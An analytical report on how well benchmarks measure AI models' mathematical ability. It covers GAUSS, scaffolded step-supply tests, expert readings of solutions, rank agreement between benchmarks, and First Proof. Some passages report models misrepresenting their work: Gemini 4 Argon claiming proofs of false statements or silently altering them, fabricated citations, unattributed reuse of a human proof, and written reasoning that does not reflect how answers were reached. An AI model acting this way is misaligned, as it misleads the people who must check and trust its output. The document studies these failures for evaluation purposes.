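GPT-5-thinking's results differ most between strategies, where it failed all four problems, and sub-skills such as evaluating arguments, where it passed both problems. Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 1/15, or 0.067, for this difference, so no two sub-skills differ significantly, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

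There is slight evidence that the variation isn't all chance. In six of the seven sub-skills with two problems, GPT-5-thinking either passed both or failed both. If it had the same 42.5% chance of passing every problem, it would do so in at least six of the seven only about 7% of the time. But problems in the same sub-skill often share a topic, a format and a level of difficulty, any of which could produce this pattern.

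Marking schemes also differ between sub-skills. In one aesthetics problem, the model earns half the marks for preferring the second of two proofs and the other half for giving a consistent reason. To earn full marks on one strategy problem, it has to construct paths through a 99-by-99 grid that end at each of 4,900 different squares. A score of 100% for aesthetic judgement and 0% for strategies may therefore reflect these tasks more than the model's abilities.

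GAUSS gives scores of 0% on the basis of one response to one problem. Epoch AI was more cautious about a similar result in its analysis of competition mathematics, where models solved none of three problems rated 9 for difficulty. It named the small sample as the analysis's main limitation, even though it had run one model ten times on each of two of these problems.

### Did GPT-5-thinking improve in the areas reported?

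There is less evidence for the comparison than for the profile, because Zhang and colleagues publish no table of scores for o4-mini-high. They urge caution about the comparison because they had no full evaluation of the older model.

The reported gains, including proof writing, rest on eight problems, all of which GPT-5-thinking passed. Even if o4-mini-high failed all eight, a paired test would give *p* = 0.5 for each sub-skill with two problems and *p* = 1 for each with one, so none of the gains could be statistically significant by itself.

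The claim that other gains were marginal is also hard to interpret, because in a sub-skill with one problem, two pass-or-fail scores are either identical or 100 points apart. Zhang and colleagues may have meant small differences in marks, or a general impression of the responses.

Chance alone could produce several apparent gains. If two equally good models each had an independent 42.5% chance of passing any given GAUSS problem, the newer model would, on average, lead in about seven of the 26 sub-skills and trail in about seven others. Real models would differ less often, because some problems are easy or nearly impossible for both, but five gains would still be unsurprising if there were also several losses.

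Zhang and colleagues don't name any area in which o4-mini-high did better. If there were none, and o4-mini-high failed all eight of the problems behind the reported gains, GPT-5-thinking would have at least eight wins and no losses overall, with a *p*-value below 0.01. That would be good evidence that GPT-5-thinking was better on this set of problems, but it wouldn't show that the improvement was concentrated in the areas named.

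The list of improvements looks incomplete. Zhang and colleagues record that o4-mini-high failed a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street that GPT-5-thinking passed. The puzzle asks for the probability that two random points in a square satisfy a certain condition. They classify it under transferring methods, which is not among the reported improvements. Yet the gain in that category is at least one problem, which is as large as any possible gain in plausibility checks.

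That comparison may also have been unequal. GPT-5-thinking's published response seems to combine two answers. The first estimates the probability numerically, and the second begins with "Absolutely" and derives an exact formula, as if someone had asked a follow-up question. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they asked o4-mini-high a follow-up question. They also don't report either model's tools or the number of attempts.

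### Did the choice of problems favour the newer model?

If the team had tried out problems on o4-mini-high and kept the ones it failed, GPT-5-thinking would have looked better even if it wasn't. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. If an evaluator keeps only the problems that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% on them and the newer one scores about 50%. Rerunning the older model on those problems would reveal the bias, because it would also score about 50%.

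Zhang and colleagues don't report selecting problems this way, but they may have. Under a heading about GPT-5-thinking's responses, their description of the grading refers to "the answer generated by o4-mini-high". This looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, which would mean the project began with the older model. A list of the problems they considered and rejected would help settle whether they selected problems this way.

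The graders may have known which model they were marking. The published records label each response with the model's name, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention hiding it from the graders. This matters most when graders judge whether an explanation is clear or complete, because their expectations can easily affect those grades. MathArena's Putnam jury, by contrast, didn't know which model had written each solution.

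In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues make stronger claims than the paper and leave out its warning about the comparison. They report that GPT-5-thinking shows "clear gains" over o4-mini-high and is much stronger at identifying which area of mathematics a problem belongs to. That second claim is based on two problems, one about naming three theories in topology and the other about listing subfields of a topic in probability, and neither requires the model to classify anything. They also say GPT-5-thinking spotted invalid steps in proofs by induction that o4-mini-high often missed, but neither of the false proofs in GAUSS uses induction.

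### Are these two versions of the same model?

GPT-5-thinking is newer than o4-mini but isn't its direct successor. OpenAI sold o4-mini as a small, cheap model alongside the larger o3, so o3 would have been a more natural predecessor to compare with GPT-5-thinking. A difference between GPT-5-thinking and o4-mini-high could come from size as well as newer training.

o4-mini is strong at contest mathematics despite its small size. In a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, o4-mini scored 98.7% on the 2024 AIME and 99.5% on the 2025 exam with tools, while the larger o3 scored 95.2% and 98.4%. A small model may still know less about specialised subjects, and several of the reported gains involve such knowledge, including the uses of a theory in topology and the contents of a recent paper on random curves. GAUSS could therefore have detected a real difference in what GPT-5-thinking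 and o4-mini-high know, even if "reading" is the wrong name for it. Testing o3 on the same problems would have helped to separate the effect of size from that of a new generation.

### What did the researchers plan to do next?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used few problems, that GAUSS doesn't cover all of mathematics, and that proofs and creative work are hard to grade. Their case for skill profiles depends more on what a larger version of GAUSS could do than on these first results. Developers could track the same skills over time to see which improve as models grow and which stay weak. They could also compare training methods, for example by checking whether abstract thinking improves only after reinforcement learning. Users could check a model's weak points before relying on it for a particular job.

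The GAUSS researchers planned to collect more problems from volunteers and label each one by both skill and subject. Evaluators could then compare memory and reading across algebra, geometry and probability, which would help separate skill from topic. The researchers also planned to have language models grade responses, calibrate those graders against human marks, and let experts overrule them. According to their blog post, they also planned to experiment with training models on the GAUSS problems.

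The larger version doesn't seem to have appeared. In October 2025, the project's GitHub page, GAUSS Math, listed one public repository, which held its website and blog. There also seem to be no published replications, no profiles of later models and no full set of results for o4-mini-high.

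## Can the solutions themselves show where a model is weak?

A pass-or-fail grade leaves out most of what a solution contains. In GAUSS, GPT-5-thinking failed the integral problem despite finding the right decimal value, and failed the five-number problem because it overlooked one case. Both failures count as zero in the profile, but they suggest different weaknesses. An evaluator can look for where a model went wrong by giving it part of the solution and seeing whether it can finish, or by asking mathematicians to read what it wrote.

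### What happens when a model gets part of the solution?

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, automated the first approach. The name stands for Scaffolded Task Design, and "scaffolding" is a term from educational research for support that a teacher gradually withdraws. A "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, prepares each problem in four stages:

1. It splits the problem into steps, each a single operation, and works out the answer to every step.
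2. It writes a series of easier versions. One includes the answer to step 1, the next adds the answer to step 2, and so on. No version includes the answer to the last step.
3. It tries to solve all of these versions. If it fails any of them, the software discards the problem, because one of the supplied answers is probably wrong.
4. It assigns each step to a skill on a list that it drew up from groups of similar steps.

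The model under test attempts the original problem and, if it fails, the easier versions. Its minimum scaffolding level, *k*, is the smallest number of supplied answers with which it succeeds. A model that needs no help has *k* = 0, and one that fails every version has *k* = −1.

In one problem, Brandon is free from 11 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi is free from 9 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5. The model has to count the half-hour meetings they could hold that start on the hour or half hour, and give the answer in JSON, a standard data format.

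| Step | Skill | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find when both are free | Overlap of time intervals | 11 to 11:30 |
| List the possible meetings | Counting time slots | One, at 11 |
| Count them | Counting time slots | 1 |
| Format the answer | JSON output | The number 1 in JSON |

A model might answer 2 because it wrongly includes 4:30, the moment Brandon's free time ends and Levi's begins. If it answers correctly once given the overlap, *k* is 1. If it must also be given the list of meetings, *k* is 2.

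An and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. After filtering, they had 1,448 problems about dates and times, 1,176 from GSM8K and 773 hard problems from MATH. Without help, the models solved 18% to 46% of the date problems, 78% to 94% of the GSM8K problems and 25% to 46% of the MATH problems. A model's bottleneck on a problem is the set of steps it needed help with. On the MATH problems, the most common bottleneck was translating the problem into algebra, which accounted for 41 to 63 problems per model.

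Models with similar scores could have different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-3B solved 31.8% of the date problems and Granite-3.3-8B solved 32.5%. The next table covers 61 of those problems, which all take the same five steps: convert units, do two calculations with durations, convert units again, and write the result in JSON.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Failed with all the help |
|---|---|---|---|
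| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 32 | 1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 13 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 36 | 17 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 6 | 36 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 19 | 36 |

Qwen2.5-3B solved 15 more of these problems than Granite-3.3-8B. A paired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 or less, regardless of how many problems both models solved. The two models therefore probably have different strengths despite their equal totals. But an evaluator could have found this gap by sorting the problems by type, without supplying any steps.

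Some models may struggle with this combination of skills because of formatting, though An and colleagues describe the combination as fundamentally difficult for them. With all the help, a model only has to put a known result into JSON, but Llama-3.2-3B still failed 36 times. It also scored the lowest of the six models, 38%, on a separate test of JSON output. The three models that scored best on that test failed only one problem in total with all the help.

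The separate skill tests also have problems. The six models scored only 11% to 29% at extracting numbers from GSM8K's word problems, even though they solved 78% to 94% of those problems, which requires that skill. The test probably measures something else, such as how well a step makes sense outside its original problem.

### Does help at one step reveal a weak skill?

Giving a model any correct step of a solution leaves it fewer chances to make a mistake, so this helps even a model with no particular weakness. Suppose two models each solve 59% of a set of five-step problems. One has a 90% chance of getting each step right. The other has a 99% chance on every step except step 2, where its chance is 61.5%.

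| Answers supplied | Equally reliable at every step | Weak at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| Step 1 | 66% | 60% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 73% | 97% |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 90% | 99% |

Both models improve with help, but only the second improves sharply at one point. That jump is the evidence of a weak skill.

An and colleagues checked that the supplied answers caused the improvement. They took problems that three of the models had failed alone but solved with help, and replaced each supplied answer with a blank placeholder. The models then solved only 8% to 14% of the problems. This shows that the answers matter, but not that the models were weak at the supplied steps, because the answers would also help the equally reliable model in the table.

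The bottleneck counts have a related weakness. If a model goes wrong at steps 2 and 4, it succeeds only when given the answers to the first four steps. The bottleneck then includes steps 1 and 3, which the model could do itself. An and colleagues acknowledge that supplying steps cumulatively makes it harder to blame a single skill. Supplying each step on its own would help.

The results also depend on how the teacher divides the problems. When An and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Claude Opus 4.6 on the date problems, on average 3.7 of each model's five most common bottlenecks stayed the same. Filtering also made the MATH set easier. Granite-3.3-8B solved 36.6% of the original set but 46.4% of the problems that remained.

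The method could be adapted to compare two versions of a model. If Heron 2's lead comes from modular arithmetic, giving both versions the result of a modular arithmetic step should shrink the lead more than giving them the result of another, equally hard step. This works only if both models solve the problem in a way that uses the step. For example, a model that computes 7²⁰²⁶ in Python gains little from being told the remainder when 7² is divided by 10.

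Help doesn't have to include any mathematics. In *Vibe Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave AI models general instructions such as "verify with code" for Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), on which the gold-medal AI systems had scored zero. The models found the correct answer, 2112, and a complete proof. The instructions didn't reveal any of the solution, so the models may have had the necessary mathematics but failed to check and organise their work. However, the researchers also gave the models Python and stored notes, used different models for exploring and proving, and needed several attempts, so the result doesn't show which form of help mattered.

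### What did experts notice in the work of 2025 models?

Supplying steps requires someone to choose them in advance, while a reader can follow whatever route the model took. Early readings of o3-mini's solutions were mixed. The model often caught its own mistakes in its high-scoring FrontierMath run. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its writer, a former competitor in school contests, knew of no recent IMO problem that o3-mini could solve at high effort. On the writer's old high-school contests, the model did somewhat worse than the writer had in ninth grade. Both impressions could be right, because FrontierMath asks for an answer while an IMO problem requires a proof.

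Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, published in October 2025, examines one model more fully. Google paid for the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Its staff entered all 350 FrontierMath problems by hand in the Gemini app and examined ten attempts at each of two IMO problems. Two mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik, also tried the model on their own work. Deep Think scored 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a record at the time. GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost all of the corrected version, so these findings describe an old model.

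Epoch AI attributed the record to better background knowledge and more precise calculation. The problem writers had rated each problem from 1 to 5 for the background, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think did worse on problems that demanded more background (a correlation of −0.22) or precision (−0.24), but the correlation with creativity was only −0.09. Epoch AI took this as a sign that FrontierMath mainly tests knowledge and precision. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The problem writers may also be poor judges of how much creativity a model needs, since a model that has already learned the relevant trick doesn't have to invent it.

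The IMO problems gave clearer results. In one, a snail must cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, on which 2,022 monsters are hidden. It has to start again whenever it meets a monster, and the question is how many attempts it needs to guarantee a crossing. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of its ten attempts, which would score 40% on a final-answer test. But its argument was wrong every time, so a reader grading the proofs gives it zero. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then claimed that some third attempt must succeed, without describing one. If the monsters lie along a diagonal, nothing guarantees that the third attempt will succeed.

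Deep Think also failed all ten attempts at the other problem, a harder one about functions. It proved some standard properties but not the unusual one that the solution needs. Epoch AI had chosen the snail problem as a test of creativity and this one as a test of intricate proof. Because the model failed both, the results alone can't show which ability it lacked more.

In geometry, the reading revealed a difference between models that get the same answers. One AIME problem asks where the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 meets a copy of itself turned by 60° around the origin. Earlier models derived an equation for the turned parabola and then solved a fourth-degree equation:

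3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.

Anyone who notices the symmetry needs to solve only *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0. Deep Think came closer to that solution because it used the fact that rotating a point about the origin doesn't change its distance from the origin. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that Grok 4 still favoured long, low-level calculation. A test that checks only answers would give both approaches the same score.

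The mathematicians disagreed most about citations. On six of Ivanisvili's eight research problems, Deep Think cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. GPT-5 Pro did much better on the same problems. But Romik found Deep Think's references accurate, both in its proof of a lemma in number theory and in its survey of a famous open problem. The two mathematicians asked about different topics, which may explain the difference.

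Romik also asked Deep Think to find mistakes in a graduate textbook Romik had written. Many of its reports were false alarms, apparently because it had misread the PDF, but it found a real logical error in the discussion of a proof. This is a better test of whether a model can evaluate arguments than GAUSS's two false proofs, because the model had to find the error among many pages of sound mathematics.

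### What can a reader learn from repeated failures?

In 2026, expert readers also judged research-level answers in projects such as First Proof. The best model there got six or seven of ten problems right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). Such verdicts don't usually show which step of a solution is hard for a model. Naskręcki, who wrote a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, tried to identify the hard step in that problem in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. The undated analysis, produced with help from Claude Code, covers 11 independent attempts by an unnamed frontier model.

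Only one of the 11 attempts reached the right answer, so the model's pass@1 on this problem was 9%. Naskręcki divided the solution into seven steps and recorded which ones each attempt found fully or in part. All 11 at least partly found the first two steps, which identify a simpler structure and calculate one of its properties. Eight at least partly recognised that the objects in the problem belong to a special class. Only the successful attempt fully found the last step, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation.

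The ten wrong answers also fell into three groups, which a score would not distinguish. Three attempts estimated the answer from smaller cases, and all three estimates were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high, which suggests a shared mistake. Two others answered zero because they took one part of the answer vanishing to mean that there was nothing to count. The remaining five submitted programs that gave wrong answers.

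In the table of steps, the symmetry step was complete only in the successful attempt, but so were two earlier steps, recognising the special class and finding a counting formula. The table therefore doesn't establish Naskręcki's conclusion that the symmetry is the bottleneck. Giving the model the symmetry in new attempts would test this. If the model still failed, something earlier was probably also blocking it.

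Naskręcki also reports that attempts in which the model wrote programs averaged 3.4 out of 7, against 0.6 for the others, and suggests that programming forces a model to reason more carefully. These averages omit the successful attempt and one of the attempts that answered zero. Including them gives 4.0 and 1.0, so the gap remains. But the cause could run the other way, because a model can write a useful program only after it has understood much of the problem.

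The published average score for the ten failed attempts, 2.2, does not match the table of steps. Naskręcki's rule gives one point for each step found fully and half a point for each found in part, and applying it to the table gives an average of 2.9. The pattern across steps is more informative than either average.

### How far can a reader trust the written working?

Reading solutions takes so much expert time that samples are usually small. Deep Think failed all ten attempts at the snail problem, but its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, using an exact 95% interval. For the share of research conversations like Ivanisvili's that contain bad citations, the same kind of interval runs from 35% to 97%, even if those eight conversations were a random sample. A single attempt can be especially misleading. Deep Think failed one of Romik's problems that the older and generally weaker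 o3-mini had solved.

Readers may also judge the same solution differently. One might call the snail failure a lack of creativity, and another a failure to check a claim. Neither Epoch AI nor Naskręcki reports having two people classify the same errors independently, so it is unclear how often readers would agree.

Knowing the model's name or the result can also influence a reader. Ivanisvili and Romik knew they were testing Deep Think, and Naskręcki knew which attempt had succeeded. A reader who knows that an answer is right may treat a vague passage as a completed step. The model's tone can influence a reader too. The mathematician Yang-Hui He, quoted in Scientific American, called o4-mini's confident manner "proof by intimidation", because a claim made with enough authority scares people. Tone did not indicate correctness in Naskręcki's sample, where the one correct solution gave its answer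 as "our best guess".

Readers often see only part of a model's working. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens, so users comparing GPT-5-thinking with o4-mini-high can normally judge only the finished responses. Deep Think's working was hidden too, although some of its responses referred to a "thought block" and included a note, partway through a proof, that an argument from that block had failed. A reader who sees only the finished response can't tell how many approaches the model tried first.

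Newer results have the same limitation. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only ten came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, and they object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show how the model found the argument.

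Even the full working may not show how a model reached its answer. An and colleagues raise this concern, citing a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues on whether written reasoning matches the process behind it. Deep Think's snail solutions are a likely example. Its argument didn't support the answer 3, so the model must have got the answer some other way. It may have guessed, or it may have remembered the answer, because the problem had been public since 2024. In another problem, Deep Think used a correct formula but attributed it to a paper that didn't contain it, so the formula must have come from somewhere else.

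An evaluator with access to a model's working can test whether the answer depends on it, for example by changing a number in the middle and letting the model continue from there. If the model gives its original answer without mentioning or correcting the change, the answer probably didn't depend on that line. Outsiders can't run this test on models whose working is hidden, but they can supply a step and see whether the answers improve. Supplied steps are therefore more useful than written explanations for comparing closed models, provided the evaluator has enough problems on which both models use the step.

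## Do different mathematics tests rank models in the same order?

A model that is better than another at mathematics in general should also score higher on tests with different authors, formats and topics. Rankings from different tests agree well about which models are strong and which are weak, but they agree less about models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones people usually compare.

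### How closely do benchmark rankings agree?

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks in mathematics and other fields rank models. For each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, near 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are opposite. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on another only a little better than its rank on a coding test would.

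The usual formula for *n* models without ties is

1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. With five models, swapping the top two lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and swapping two separate pairs of neighbours lowers it to 0.8. A typical pair of mathematics tests could therefore disagree about which model is best. Five models are also very few. Two unrelated rankings of five models would reach 0.8 or more one time in 15.

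Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period give higher correlations, because almost any test separates models released years apart. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the tests rank similarly capable models in the same order.

The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.95 that Dekoninck and colleagues found, across 28 models, between scores on MathArena's monthly final-answer questions and on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The correlation is still reassuring, because a language model drafts MathArena's questions and human experts wrote FrontierMath's. But the two tests rank Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon differently. On Tier 4, Opus 5.5 scored 95% and Argon 78%. On MathArena's 157 questions from August to October 2026, Argon scored about 84% and Opus 5.5 about 83%. The Tier 4 gap is of borderline statistical significance, with a *p*-value between about 0.02 and 0.07 depending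 on which problems each model failed. The two evaluators also used different harnesses.

### Do answers and proofs give the same order?

The table uses MathArena's results to compare seven models that were current in spring 2026. It shows each model's average score on final-answer contests and its score for its proofs on the 2026 USAMO.

| Model | Final answers | USAMO proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
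| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The rank correlation between final-answer and proof scores is 0.86, so models rank in mostly the same order on both. The gaps between models differ much more. Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points on final answers and by 51 on proofs.

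The changes in order are weaker evidence, because the USAMO has only six problems, worth seven marks each. Opus 4.6 falls behind DeepSeek-v4-Pro by about six marks out of 42, which is less than the value of one problem. Dekoninck and colleagues say their proof contests are too small to compare models reliably.

A separate test with pictures somewhat supports the proof ranking. On 168 multiple-choice problems from the Kangaroo contest for schoolchildren, GPT-5.5 came first, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. These four models finished in the same order on the USAMO, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on final answers.

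### Why does Gemini 4 Argon change places?

By autumn 2026, MathArena had replaced the contests with three tests drawn from recent research: final-answer questions, the false claims in BrokenArXiv, and formal proofs. The scores below are from October for the first two tests and from September for formal proofs.

| Model | Final answers | False claims | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
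| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% | – |

The rank correlation between the final-answer and false-claim tests was 0.9 in August, 0.56 in September and 0.4 in October. Argon accounts for all of the disagreement, since the other four models rank in the same order on both tests in all three months.

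Argon scores poorly on false statements because of how it responds when it can't find a proof. A response earns three points for identifying the statement as false, two for saying that the proof is incomplete or that the statement was changed, one for changing the statement without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved the original statement. A model that always said its proof was incomplete would score 66.7%. Argon scored 39.8%, which means it often claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so. It could score considerably higher by admitting failure, even if it got no better at mathematics.

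GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't get its high score just by giving up, since in September it claimed a full proof in 66% of its responses to true statements and in 2% of its responses to the corresponding false ones. This kind of honesty matters a lot to a mathematician who has to check the proofs, but it is a different ability from finding them. Whether Argon is a weaker mathematician than Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on which of these abilities a user means.

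The formal-proof ranking looks even less like the final-answer ranking. In September, the rank correlation for the four models that took both tests was 0.2. But the top three are within six problems of one another, so chance could easily explain their order. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 9 of the 53 problems, is far behind.

The tests also differ in subject, with about half of the formal problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects, while geometry and topology is the largest area in the final-answer test. The reviewer who selects formal problems also keeps only those whose proofs seem practical to write in Lean. A model could therefore rank differently on the two tests because of the subject, the Lean programming or the kind of proof, and the scores alone can't separate these explanations.

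### Does it matter who writes the questions?

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage on questions it wrote. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Argon each generated 65 final-answer questions from papers published in September, and four models attempted all three sets.

| Model taking the test | Questions by Sol | Questions by Opus 5.5 | Questions by Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
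| Opus 5.5 | 83.9% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The models ranked in the same order each time, and Argon did worst on its own questions. But Sol's lead over Argon was 17 points on one set and 38 on another, so tests can rank models in the same order and still show very different gaps between them.

Models may rank in a different order on other kinds of mathematical work. Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to write a post for MathArena's blog. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest problem solvers, wrote technically strong posts that were too long and specialised for the blog's readers. Only Opus wrote a post that was very relevant and had new insights. One post per model is too little to establish a ranking. But choosing and explaining a topic is part of a mathematician's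 job, and the usual tests don't measure it.

### How did First Proof test research mathematics?

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, takes problems from its contributors' own work. The contributors have solved these problems but have never made the proofs public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four AI systems did on ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

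For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. No system made substantial progress on one of the other three, which concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes. Its contributor, Larry Guth, had spent a third of his time on it for about two weeks. Yet one system solved a problem about random equations that had taken its three contributors four to five weeks, using an approach that was new to the referees. The time people need to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model.

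One problem illustrates why the project needs expert referees. Take several coins that each come up heads with probability *p*, and give them weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. If *p* is 0.4 and there are three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two coins come up heads. The probability of this is 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the condition fails for *p* = 0.4.

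The contributors had proved the claim for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil, a harness by a mainly academic team, proved it for every *p* of the form 1/*k*, and for 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. It also showed that the claim fails between 1/3 and 1, except at 1/2. Neither solution is complete, and a program that compared final answers could not have graded them. The referees passed ProofCouncil's solution, judging its mathematics correct and partly new, and rejected the solution from a UCLA harness because it relied on a false claim.

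A solution can pass without meeting a journal's standards. On a problem about Möbius bands, three systems passed by adapting an earlier proof by the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, without properly crediting it. Two of them reused the labels from the original. The referees could not mark a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were.

Technical failures also affected the comparison. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem, and the developers of Momus, a harness from Princeton, reported that errors corrupted at least four of its calls to the underlying model. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed all ten problems in a 30-minute trial before the test. The other three systems ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which was not included in the trial. The selection would have favoured Momus's rivals if the organisers had dropped any problem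 because Gemini solved it, although the organisers report dropping only two problems at the trial stage.

### What happened in the third batch?

The third batch used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof (2026) announced the main results on 14 October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct solutions by each of the five systems.

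| System | Description | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic harness built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model without an added harness | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic harness | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | System built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, which implies earlier scores of 7 and 5. The cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model. The newer models are probably better, but the scores alone are weak evidence of this, because the problems were different and a rise from 5 to 7 out of 10 could easily be chance.

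Ten problems are also too few to separate ProofCouncil from GPT-6 Astra. Even if ProofCouncil solved every problem that Astra did and two more, a paired test gives *p* = 0.5. ProofCouncil's 9 out of 10 is compatible with a long-run success rate from 55% to nearly 100%, and Astra's 7 out of 10 with a rate from 35% to 93%. The harness plausibly helps, because it checks and revises Astra's work, but it costs 52 times as much. Running Astra alone 52 times would cost about the same and might solve as many problems, though someone would have to pick out the correct proofs.

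With negative scores, the ranking depends on whether a system declines problems it would probably get wrong. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. If a correct solution earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined problem 0, Siege would score +1, while a system that answered all ten problems and got four right would score −2. Counting only correct solutions would put the second system ahead, but a mathematician who has to check every proof might prefer Siege.

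### Is the open-weight gap really so wide?

Astra's lead over Humanize is the clearest result in the third batch. Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed (*p* = 0.016). The gap seems smaller on general benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of many kinds of work, GPT-6 Astra scores 53 and Kimi K3 scores 44.

Measured in time, the difference also looks larger than usual. First Proof contrasts its result with the lag of roughly four months that Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026. Reviewers considered the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put the Kimi system at least ten months behind, but the reviewers' comparison is only an impression, because GPT-5.2 Pro didn't attempt these problems. On MathArena's tests, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was four to six months behind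 the leading models.

The difficulty of the problems can explain part of the wide gap in scores. If Kimi's odds of solving any problem were a tenth of Astra's, Kimi would score 76% on an easy test where Astra scores 97%, a gap of 21 points. On a set of ten harder problems where Astra scores 70%, Kimi would score 19% on average and would fail all ten about 12% of the time. The same difference in ability could therefore produce a modest gap on a general benchmark and a much larger one in First Proof.

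The conditions were also unequal. Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, while Siege and Humanize apparently could not. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, so it did not lack computation, but Kimi K3 might have done better in a different harness. A fairer test of the models would run Astra and Kimi K3 in the same harness with the same web access.

### What does FrontierMath Erdős add?

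First Proof's problems already have human solutions, while *FrontierMath Erdős* uses problems that nobody had solved when the benchmark began. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Models answer in Lean, so experts don't need to referee the answers.

GPT-6 Astra's two solutions under the standard budget are too few to rank it reliably against the four models that scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 5%, higher than Astra's measured 3%, could still score 0 out of 68.

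Astra's additional attempts, some with larger budgets, suggest that success depends mostly on the problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems: one in all six attempts, another in all four, and three in only some attempts. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Repeating the test would therefore provide little evidence of how a model would do on other open problems. All of these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run.

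Some of the 68 problems are also closely related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might solve several of them. Three others are versions of one question about colouring the plane.

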